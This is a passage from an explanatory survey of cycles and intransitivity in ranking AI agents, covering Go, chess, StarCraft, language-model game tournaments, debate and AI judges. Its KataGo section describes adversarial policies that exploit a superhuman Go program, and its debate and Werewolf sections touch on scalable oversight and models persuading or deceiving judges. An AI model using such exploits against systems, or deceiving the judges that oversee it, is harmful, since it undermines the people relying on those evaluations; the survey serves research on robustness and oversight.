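Nash averaging can also compare agents across tasks, with the second manager choosing tasks. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first place, although several programs had higher ordinary averages. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the Atari collection contained too many games that suited the programs of the time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even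 when plenty of data is available, and that it provides no way to give important tasks more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues had also warned that the method takes control away from the user.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) computes a separate equilibrium for each context and tests this approach on language models and on five driving agents in 256 settings. In the driving test, the method coped with cycles and recovered the true evaluation more accurately than rival methods. The preferences came from three judges who were each consistent, so any cycles arose from pooling the judges, as in Condorcet's paradox, and are not evidence that driving agents form cycles themselves.

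### The spinning top hypothesis

The frequency of cycles may depend on the players' skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that level. The shape is widest at middling skill, where many styles of play counter one another. It narrows towards perfect play because few styles survive there, so skill decides the result. It is also narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

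"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that some games contain enormous cycles. In the proof, players use harmless early moves as a code. Each strategy has a number, and a table, which can be filled in any way, lists which strategy should beat which. Both players first signal their numbers through their moves, then look up the table, and the designated loser loses on purpose. If each player can send n bits before the result is settled, 2ⁿ strategies can realise any table, including one huge cycle. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half of the board, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Even noughts and crosses allows any table of 47 strategies.

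Nobody would play these strategies to win. The proof establishes that long cycles exist somewhere, but not that they become rarer as skill rises. Czarnecki and colleagues tested that by taking measurements in StarCraft II and eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each board game, they used standard search programs to create about 1,000 agents, some of which tried to lose. They varied how far ahead each agent looked and the random choices it made.

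"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measures cycling with Nash clustering. The analyst finds the Nash equilibrium for the whole field, which is a mix of agents, and puts every agent in that mix in the first cluster. The analyst then removes those agents and repeats the procedure on the rest. In the table above, A, B and C form the first cluster and D forms the second. If each side plays the best mix of agents from its own cluster, an earlier cluster always does at least as well as a later one. A large cluster indicates that there are many strategies and none dominates the others. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at intermediate skill levels.

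The way the researchers made the agents probably accounts for part of this shape. A program that looked only a few moves ahead chose at random when its search did not reach the end of the game, so fifty random seeds produced fifty different players. In a game short enough to search completely, those random choices disappear and the seeds produce duplicate players, which the researchers removed. The nine games did not include full-size Go or chess, so the claim about strong players of those games was an extrapolation.

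### Chess and xiangqi

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) looked for the same shape in human play. It drew on more than a billion online games, sampling 120,000 a month from Lichess and adding a year of games from a second site. The number of three-way cycles and the size of the Nash clusters both peaked at ratings of 1300 to 1700. Most players are in that range, and the paper suggests that many get stuck there because they meet so many counter-strategies.

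The method makes this hard to accept. The "strategies" are rating bands rather than individual players, so a cycle means, for example, that players rated around 1500 collectively did worse than expected against a slightly lower band. Neighbouring bands are nearly even, and chance creates the most false cycles in nearly even matchups. Where two bands never met, Sanjaya and colleagues used the Elo predictions, which are always transitive. Such gaps are most likely at the extremes, so the procedure itself tends to produce a peak in cycles at the middle ratings.

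*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar peak in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using the same method on only about 10,000 human games. It also gives more direct evidence from machine play. The researchers took three successive versions of a program trained by self-play and had each pair play at least 100 games. The first beat the second 62% of the time, the second beat the third 54%, and the third apparently beat the first 63% (the text misnames this last pair). The cycle is unproven, because if the second and third versions were evenly matched, the second would still win at least 54 of 100 decisive games about a quarter of the time. The evidence for circulation is stronger, since the three log-odds add up to about 1.18, more than three standard errors from zero if each pair played 100 decisive games. That evidence is weaker if the researchers picked this trio from many.

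Li and colleagues then trained a program, JiangJun, against a population of its earlier versions weighted by a Nash equilibrium. JiangJun beat the self-play program in more than 85% of games. To check for hidden weaknesses, they trained a new opponent against each program. The opponent trained against the self-play program won 25.5% of their games, while the one trained against JiangJun won 8.4%.

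### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind faced the same problem on a larger scale with AlphaStar, the program that reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019. Agents trained by self-play alone tended to forget how to beat older strategies, so DeepMind built a league in which agents kept playing against all previous members. Some agents in the league, called "exploiters", were trained to find weaknesses in the others and did not have to be good all-round players. If an exploiter found a plan that worked against a strong agent, that agent had to learn to counter it without losing its other skills.

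AlphaStar's final league had 900 agents covering StarCraft's three playable races. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the league had the spinning-top shape, but cautioned that this reflected AlphaStar's training as much as StarCraft itself. The earliest agents looked like deliberate losers because all later ones had trained to beat them. Cycles appeared once the exploiters joined, and exploiters were designed to produce counter-strategies. The league therefore shows that capable StarCraft programs can form cycles, but provides little evidence about how often independently developed programs would do so.

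### Transitive but not additive

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, argue that people are too quick to blame cycles when Elo ratings fail. A game can be fully transitive even if its log-odds do not add up along a chain of players, as in the earlier example where A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time.

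Their remedy gives each player i a strength u and a positive "consistency" v, with

log-odds that i beats j = vᵢ · vⱼ · (uᵢ − uⱼ)

The stronger player is always the favourite. Consistency determines how reliably a player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the example, A can have strength 1 and consistency 0.023, B 0.5 and 3.43, and C 0 and 1.72. The log-odds that B beats C are then 3.43 × 1.72 × 0.5, or about 2.95, so B wins about 95% of the time. A is the strongest player, but it wins only slightly more than half its games.

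This is a special case of the two-number model behind *Close and Sort*. Each player can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two numbers. If the origin lies outside the area the points enclose, the players have a strict order, and the numbers can be rewritten as strengths and consistencies. If the origin lies inside, a single cycle runs through all the players. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any table of log-odds is a sum of such two-number games, at most one of which is transitive. They call a game transitive if its largest component is transitive.

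Chess easily met this standard. The data were 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players from 2019 and 2020, and the model fitted only to pairs with more than 80 games had a strict order. StarCraft tournaments, with 1.7 million games among 20,000 players, looked less orderly than chess but still mainly transitive. This agrees with Lee and Chen's finding that extra numbers improve predictions for StarCraft.

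The paper's title is stronger than its data support. A game whose main component is transitive can still have smaller cyclic ones, and the chess data came only from players skilled enough that the spinning top hypothesis predicts few cycles among them. The result does show that human experts in these games can mostly be ranked in a consistent order.

### KataGo's defeats

The strongest evidence that cycles persist at high skill comes from Go. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat it. Each opponent started from random play and faced frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones. The opponent could query KataGo's network for its response to a position but could not inspect the network's internals.

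The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo chose moves from its network's first judgement without looking ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the opponent. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then blocked this trick and trained a second opponent, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. This opponent lured KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. The literature calls this a "cyclic" attack because of the ring, not because of any cycle in results. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the group.

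More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games against the second opponent. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the opponent won 72% of 50 games. Yet this opponent loses to human amateurs, as members of the public confirmed when the team put it on a Go server for a month. Amateurs beat the opponent, the opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, all by margins too wide for chance to be a plausible explanation.

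One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat anyone. Other people used the attack successfully against several other leading programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. Within months, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

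Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs, and newly trained opponents defeated all of them:

- **More training on ring positions.** A new opponent beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Another found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move.
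- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds the defender lost only a few per cent of games to attacks it had trained on. A fresh opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 positions per move.
- **A different kind of network.** The team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design that builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Ring attacks beat it too.

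That last result makes the network design an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots. Wang and colleagues suggest training against populations, as in AlphaStar's league. JiangJun's results in xiangqi offer some support, since a newly trained opponent won only 8% of its games against the program, but that opponent may not have trained for long enough.

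### A cycle in skill or a local flaw

Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the idea that play becomes more transitive as skill rises. One could reply that the cycle comes from a local flaw in KataGo, a much stronger player than the opponent that beats it. The opponent barely plays Go beyond one trick, and KataGo remains better than amateurs at almost everything else the game requires. If the field contained only KataGo, the opponent and an amateur, Nash averaging would rate all three equal, which is absurd as a measure of their skill at Go.

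The repeated rounds of attack and defence partly support that view. Each new attacker or defender usually beat every earlier agent on the other side, so the contest mostly progressed instead of cycling.

But the flaw is hard to dismiss as a bug, because judging whether a large group of stones is safe is a basic part of Go. Amateurs can do it for ring-shaped groups, and several superhuman programs could not. A cycle also exists without an unusual specialist, since the expert who learned the trick beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and they would presumably beat him. KataGo's skill at Go is therefore uneven, and its average strength hid this weakness.

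The two descriptions are compatible, because a local flaw is enough to create hard intransitivity if some weaker player can exploit it. KataGo's defeat is also consistent with the spinning top hypothesis, which predicts that cycles disappear near perfect play, since KataGo is far from perfect. But the defeat shows that an agent can be superhuman and still be part of a cycle.

KataGo's opponents differ from the agents in the earlier surveys mainly in how researchers found them. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled ordinary search programs, and Bertrand and colleagues used games between people trying to win against everyone. Wang and colleagues searched for opponents that would beat KataGo specifically. Balduzzi and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that an agent which seems plainly worse than another may belong to a cycle that has been only partly observed. For example, someone who has seen only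 rock and paper will conclude that paper is better. KataGo had been in public use for about three years, including as a practice partner for professionals, before anyone trained the opponent that completed the cycle.

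## Language models in direct contest: chess, poker, Werewolf and debate

KataGo and AlphaStar each play a single game. A language model can attempt any game that can be described in text, so evaluators can pit the same models against each other in several games and see whether their ranking changes. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, run Game Arena, a public platform for such contests. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports full tournaments in three games between models that led the field in February 2026.

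| Game | Models | Amount of play | Official ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 11 | 40 games per pair | Elo ratings from a Bradley-Terry fit |
| Poker | 10 | 20,000 hands per pair | chips won per 100 hands |
| Werewolf | 8 | 31,472 games with eight players each | win rates in each role, combined |

In each game, a model read a text description of the position and the play so far, then answered with one action in a fixed format. The models had no outside tools or special training. Each model in a pair played White in half of their chess games, and the pair replayed every sequence of poker cards with the hands swapped, so unequal conditions are unlikely to have caused cycles in either game.

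### Chess

Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview (1297), OpenAI's o3 (1009) and GPT-5.2 (933), then Grok 4 (773), Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning (632) and GPT-5 mini (525). Three Claude 4.5 models scored between 122 and 236. DeepSeek V3.2 came last with a rating of zero, which anchors the scale. The 288-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash Preview and o3 implies an 84% win rate for the Gemini model.

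Part of the spread reflects how reliably the models make legal moves. They get no list of legal moves, and a model that fails four times to make a legal move on a single turn loses the game. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game and often more than ten, while the best Gemini model averaged fewer than one retry per five games. The weaker models made most of their illegal moves late in the game, after play had moved past familiar openings.

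The models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the ranking might have depended on how well each knew it. To check, the researchers ran a second tournament in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking stayed the same except that the two Gemini models swapped places.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted cycles only in Werewolf. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess, too few to establish a cycle among closely matched models. Leaving draws aside, a model must win at least 26 of 40 games to rule out an even contest at the 5% level, and establishing a cycle takes three such results. The tournament therefore can't show whether language models form the most cycles at intermediate skill, as the spinning top hypothesis would predict.

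### Werewolf

Werewolf is a game of hidden roles. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who know each other and eliminate one player each night. The other six form the village, including a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player. By day everyone talks and then votes on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number. Because werewolves have to deceive villagers who are trying to detect them, Google DeepMind also presents the game as a safe setting for studying manipulation.

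Werewolf is played in teams, so the researchers count a win for model A over model B whenever A is on the winning side of a game and B is on the losing side. One game gives up to twelve such comparisons, because each of the two werewolves opposes six villagers. For each pair of models, the researchers then check which has more wins over the other.

The full data contained no cycle. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came out ahead of all seven rivals, Gemini 3 Flash Preview ahead of six, and so on down to GPT-5 mini, which was ahead of none. To see how much this result depended on chance, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 31,472 games each from the data, allowing repeats. They found an average of 0.047 cycles per sample, so at most 47 samples contained any. With samples of only 1,000 games, the average rose to 2.048.

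Noise would produce such a rise, because chance creates more false cycles when there are fewer games. If all eight models were equally good, chance would create an average of 14 circular triads among the 56 groups of three, and more cycles if longer ones were counted too. Even 2.048 is far below that, so a sample of 1,000 games already shows most of the order.

The models' exact ranks are less certain than the absence of cycles. Gemini 3 Flash Preview leads GPT-5.2 by two Elo points, which implies a win rate of 50.3%, and GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by twelve. GPT-5.2 could plausibly rank anywhere from second to fourth. A resample contains a cycle if it reverses both of these narrow leads but keeps Gemini 3 Flash Preview ahead of Claude Opus 4.5.

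The eight models' Werewolf ratings span only 151 points, so the best model beats the worst about 70% of the time. Their chess ratings span more than 1,100 points. Each Werewolf player is one of eight and has limited control over whether their team wins, so detecting a cycle of the same underlying strength would take many more games in Werewolf than in chess.

The official Werewolf ranking uses a different method, which extends the two-manager game behind Nash averaging. Two managers each choose a model, and a third player chooses the role in which those two models' win rates differ most. The resulting order matched the one from pairwise wins. But this method would be poor at detecting cycles, because it gives each model a single win rate in each role. A cycle could appear only if the order of the models differed between roles, as it does between tasks in Condorcet's paradox. The order did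 vary somewhat. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning were notably weak as the Seer, who has to share secret knowledge without attracting suspicion.

All these results average over teammates. The researchers also tried to rank the 28 pairs of models as teams, counting a win when both members of one pair won and both members of the other lost. Almost half of the possible comparisons never occurred, the top three pairs tied, and the ranking was inconclusive. It is still unknown whether teams of models form cycles.

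### Poker: winning matches and winning chips

The poker tournament used two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Amounts were measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand), and both players began every hand with 100. Matches lasted 100 hands, and during a match each model could read the full record of earlier hands, including the opponent's cards, and adapt to the opponent's play. Each pair played 20,000 hands, or 200 matches if each run of 100 hands counts as one.

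The official ranking depends on chips. The study also reports how often each model finished a match ahead, and the two measures rank the models differently in several places.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Reported match results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | beat all nine opponents, with 57% to 76% of matches |
| o3 | +29.7 | beat seven, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost to GPT-5.2 |
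| Grok 4 | +27.1 | beat only three, including GPT-5 mini with 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 59%, lost narrowly to o3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | tied with o3, lost to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | lost to GPT-5 mini, which won 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | beat GPT-5 mini |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | lost to GPT-5 mini, which won 65% |
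| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | beat GPT-5 mini |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | beat both Gemini models, lost to the other seven |

GPT-5 mini accounted for about two thirds of the combined net chip losses of the four losing models, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

One reason this can happen is that a match counts as one win whether the margin is 1 chip or 1,000. Suppose a model wins 65 matches by 20 big blinds each and loses 35 by 100 each. It has won almost twice as many matches as its opponent but lost 2,200 big blinds overall, so counting matches and counting chips give opposite winners.

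But GPT-5 mini may not have lost chips to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Its overall figure is an average over nine opponents, and seven of them beat it by wide margins. If it broke even against both Gemini models, it lost an average of about 122 big blinds per 100 hands to the other seven.

The two models' playing habits may explain why this pairing went differently. GPT-5 mini raised on 98% of the hands in which it acted first. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most cautious model in the field, folded 44% of the time when an opponent opened with a raise, giving up the big blind. At those rates, GPT-5 mini would have won more than 21 big blinds per 100 hands from these folds alone. The same indiscriminate raising would lose chips against an opponent who called or raised back.

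Grok 4 is the opposite case. It ranked third in chips although it won only three of its nine pairings. When an opponent opened with a raise, it raised again 57% of the time, much more often than any other model, and the researchers attribute its profit to large margins against weaker opponents. The other nine models won an average of 95 big blinds per 100 hands against GPT-5 mini, which raised their overall profits by about 10.5 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's entire profit was 12.8 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's was 5.5. Removing GPT-5 mini could therefore change the chip ranking, just as system B's lead in the Nash averaging example depended on its huge margin over the weak system D.

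For poker played for money, chips are a better measure than match wins. *Paired comparisons for games of chance* (2023) makes this point about cash games, where how much each player wins matters more than who wins more. Game Arena also instructed the models to maximise their expected winnings, so ranking them by match wins would score them on a goal they weren't given. A ranking by total chips can't contain a cycle, but this is true of any ranking by totals and isn't a finding about poker. Comparing models in pairs by chips won can still produce a cycle, just as comparing them by match wins can.

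The match results are intransitive in at least the soft sense. GPT-5.2 won at least 57% of its matches against Grok 4, and Grok 4 won 90% against GPT-5 mini. If a single rating per model explained these results, GPT-5.2 would have won at least 92% against GPT-5 mini. Strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition, would require at least 90%, but GPT-5.2 won no more than 76% against any opponent. With 200 matches per pair, the gap between 76% and 90% is nearly four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

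Whether the match results contain a cycle depends on ten of the 45 pairings. GPT-5 mini beat both Gemini models and lost to the other seven models. GPT-5.2 and o3 also beat both Gemini models, so the results form a cycle if either Gemini model beat any of the remaining five, which are Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 and the two Claude models. For example, a Gemini 3 Pro Preview win over DeepSeek V3.2 would complete a cycle, because DeepSeek V3.2 beat GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 mini beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The study shows these ten results in a colour-coded grid but does not discuss them or look for cycles, so it neither confirms nor rules out a cycle.

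A result without cycles is possible but would look odd. The two Gemini models would have to take the last two places, below GPT-5 mini, and, leaving ties aside, Grok 4's three wins would have to be against those three models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview would then have made an overall profit without winning any pairing, except perhaps the one against the other Gemini model. This can't be ruled out, because Grok 4 made a profit while losing most of its pairings.

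A convincing cycle would also need clear margins. GPT-5 mini's 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview is weak evidence, since it would do at least that well about 9% of the time if the two models were equal. Its 65% against Gemini 3 Pro Preview is strong evidence. A well-supported cycle would therefore most likely include Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which would have to win at least 57% of its matches against one of those five models.

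### How the order changes between games

When Google DeepMind added Werewolf and poker to the platform, Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the same two Gemini models led both chess and Werewolf. In poker, GPT-5.2 won and Gemini 3 Pro Preview came eighth of ten. The order at the top therefore depended on the game, which someone who saw only the chess and Werewolf leaderboards might have missed. This table includes only the eight models that played all three games and ranks them relative to one another.

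| Model | Chess | Poker (chips) | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

In 12 of the 28 pairs, one model placed higher in all three games, and in the other 16 the order depended on the game. Such disagreement can produce a cycle when each pair is decided by which model placed higher in more games, but here it doesn't. Gemini 3 Pro Preview placed above each of the others in at least two games, Gemini 3 Flash Preview did the same against the other six, and those six also fall into a consistent order. Averaging the three ranks gives a different winner, GPT-5.2, because it never placed lower than third.

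### Thirty-nine models and ten games

A much larger tournament on the same platform does contain a cycle of this kind. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 contests between 39 mostly newer models in ten games, including checkers, a bargaining game and a word game for teams. Its poker results cover 28 of the models and are based on matches won, whereas the earlier study's official ranking was based on chips.

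Model rankings again differ between games. Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth of 39 in chess and last of 28 in poker. Among the 28 models with poker ratings, the rank correlation is 0.57 between chess and checkers but only 0.34 between chess and poker, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The rankings of three of those models form an exact case of Condorcet's paradox, in which the first model ranks above the second in most of the games, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

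| Elo rating | Chess | Checkers | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1134 | 878 | 417 |
| GPT-5.4 | 893 | 1088 | 312 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1315 | 974 | 187 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is better than GPT-5.4 at chess and poker. GPT-5.4 is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at checkers and poker. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at chess and checkers. This cycle is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals of the three ratings do not overlap in any of the games. But one trio out of the 3,276 that 28 models can form is weak evidence of how common such cycles are, and this cycle might disappear with a different choice of three games.

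The cycle also depends on counting the games in which each model leads and ignoring the margins. If a tournament picked one of the three games at random for each contest, the ratings imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would beat each of the other two models about 53% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol would beat GPT-5.4 about 56% of the time. The cycle disappears because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's large advantage over GPT-5.4 at chess outweighs its deficits in the other two games. Counting games and averaging win rates are different relations between the same models, as counting matches and counting chips are in poker.

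Plomecka and colleagues also combine all ten games in a single Bradley-Terry fit, weighting each game equally. On this scale the three models are close together, at 228 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 222 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 208 for GPT-5.4. Six other ways of combining the games gave similar rankings and kept at least four of the top five models. But the method assumes that one transitive strength can summarise performance across games, which Plomecka and colleagues list as a limitation.

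Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same combined rating in the first release, 247 and 243, but their head-to-head results varied by game. GPT-5.6 Sol won 54 of their chess games, lost 13 and drew one, and it won 118 of their 200 poker matches. Claude Opus 5 won their match-up in every other board game. Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, came last of 39 in one game. Its rating there doesn't distinguish bad play from frequent failures to return a usable move.

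The tournament also relies on transitivity to decide which contests to run. To save money, a scheduler repeatedly fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results of each game and requests fewer further contests for pairs whose order is already settled under the model. The estimate for a pair depends partly on results against shared opponents, so a few direct contests can be enough. This schedule needed 61.7% fewer contests than a uniform one would have. Pairs within 40 Elo points played about 96% of the maximum number of contests, and pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%, or roughly six contests where the maximum was 40.

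This is a sensible way to estimate a ranking. In a replay of a complete chess tournament among 18 models, the scheduler recovered almost the same order from 24% of the games. But it is the wrong design for finding cycles, because it gives the fewest games to pairs whose ratings are far apart. Some pairs in the cycle formed by KataGo, the opponent that beats it, and the amateur who beats that opponent would have such ratings. A search for cycles would instead give extra games to any pair whose first few results contradict the ratings.

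### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question and a judge picks one. Researchers study debate as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models, since each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Debate also measures persuasiveness, which itself matters for safety.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) define a debater's win rate as how often the judge picks its answer. They match each debater with a range of others and choose the Elo ratings that best predict the observed win rates. Even the best single rating for each debater may not predict those win rates well.

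A debater with the correct answer usually has an easier task, which a single rating does not capture. Khan and his co-authors therefore also give each debater separate ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect answers, and call the difference the debater's advantage. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage, so the judge was more likely to choose the correct answer when two copies of a more persuasive model debated each other.

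Two numbers per debater might seem to leave room for cycles, as they do in the blade-chest model. They don't if the debaters swap sides. Write C for a debater's correct rating and I for its incorrect rating, and let W(d) be the win rate that the Elo formula gives for a lead of d points. If A and B argue each side equally often, then

P(A beats B) = ½ · W(C_A − I_B) + ½ · W(I_A − C_B)

Because W(−d) = 1 − W(d), this is above one half exactly when C_A + I_A is greater than C_B + I_B. The debater with the larger sum is always the favourite, so the favourites cannot form a cycle. The model still allows soft intransitivity, because a single rating per debater may not fit the win rates.

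The debater more likely to win overall may not be the one that causes most concern. Suppose A has a correct rating of 200 and an incorrect rating of 0, while B has 120 and 60. A wins 69% of debates when it has the correct answer and 33% when it has the incorrect one, or 51% overall. But B's incorrect rating is 60 points higher, so B is better at making a false answer convincing, which is the relevant skill for a safety policy concerned with deception.

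*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) rated a range of debaters in a similar way, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. Debaters with higher ratings made the judge slightly more accurate. On questions about a text, stronger models had higher ratings and led to more accurate verdicts. On other questions, the debaters' ratings were closer together and judge accuracy varied less. The gap between two debaters' ratings, and so the number of debates needed to rank them, therefore depends on the questions.

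The assigned side can also give one model an advantage unrelated to the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) finds that models persuade the judge more often when they argue for the position they already favour. Assigning sides unevenly could therefore create a false cycle among equally skilled debaters, as assigning colours unevenly can in chess.

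Debaters can swap sides to offset any advantage one side has. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a round-robin in which each pair debates every question twice, changing sides in between. A debater wins the question if the judge's average confidence in that debater over the two rounds is above 50%. If the judge is 90% confident in a debater in one round and 20% in the other, the average is 55% and that debater wins, although each debater won one round. The margins in the two rounds therefore decide who wins the question, but narrow and wide wins on a question count the same in the tournament.

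The researchers then convert the results into Elo scores. They use those scores to calculate the "win rate" they publish, which is a debater's expected chance of beating an average debater, so it can't reveal a cycle.

The judge can change the ranking as well. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) rates the same Chinese-language debaters with two sets of Elo scores, one from an automatic judge called Debatrix and one from human judges. A debater that leads on one list may not lead on the other, and pooling the verdicts of several judges can itself create cycles. By the paper's estimate, about 15 debates give a new debater a fairly stable rank. That may be enough for an overall rating, but a win rate from 15 debates has a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points, and the margin against any one opponent is wider because the debates are usually spread over several.

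It is therefore unknown whether AI debaters form cycles. The results of these experiments are mainly summarised as ratings and average win rates, without the evidence needed to detect a cycle. A proper test would require publishing the result for every pair of debaters, separately for each judge, and having both debaters argue both sides of every question. Confirming a 60% win rate takes about 150 contests, so testing ten debaters, who form 45 pairs, would take about 6,750 debates for each judge.

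## Cycles made by voters and judges

In most comparisons between language models, a reader picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, without any game or debate between the models. The reader may be a member of the public, an expert or an AI judge, meaning a language model used to compare answers. No objective result determines which answer is better, so the verdict depends on the reader as well as the answers, and either can cause a cycle.

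### Three sources of cycles

Voters with different priorities can create a cycle together even if each of them is consistent. If a third of them care most about accuracy, a third about brevity and a third about tone, three models with different strengths can beat one another in a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox. On Chatbot Arena, it could happen without anyone judging all three models, because each vote covers only one pair and one prompt.

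A single judge can also produce a cycle if it uses different criteria for different pairs. Tversky's employer, for example, compares applicants by IQ when the IQ gap is large and by experience otherwise. A judge of answers might likewise prefer the answer with fewer errors when the difference is large, and the better-written one otherwise. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "situational preference" for verdicts that follow no single criterion. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) describes the same difficulty in search, where a language model decides which of two documents is more relevant to a query. A document can be relevant in several valid ways. Earlier work found more intransitive verdicts with smaller models and on subjective tasks.

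The remaining source is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. A judge that always picks the first answer will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the evaluator shows them in those orders. With random orders, such a judge produces a cycle in one triple out of four, just as coin flips do. Evaluators therefore often ask for each verdict twice, once in each order, and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes.

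The position that AI judges favour varies. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had GPT-5.4-mini compare texts in both orders. When the order decided the verdict, the model chose the first text 97% of the time on one collection of texts but only 3% on another. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), AI judges comparing two closely matched summaries tended to pick the one placed nearest to the original article in the prompt, whether the article came before or after the summaries.

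Human voters may be less biased toward an answer's position. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. Of the votes that picked a winner, 9,107 went to answer A and 9,392 (50.8%) to answer B. But the overall split can be even when many individual verdicts would flip if the answers were swapped. Feng and colleagues found that people gave conflicting verdicts on about a third of pairs in complex tasks when the order changed.

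### Twenty models on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to a fixed baseline model's on 805 instructions, such as requests for information or code. Using one baseline avoids comparing every pair of models. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether this shortcut is reliable, using answers from 20 models. For each pair of answers, they queried the judge twice in each order and averaged the probabilities it gave to each verdict. They treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

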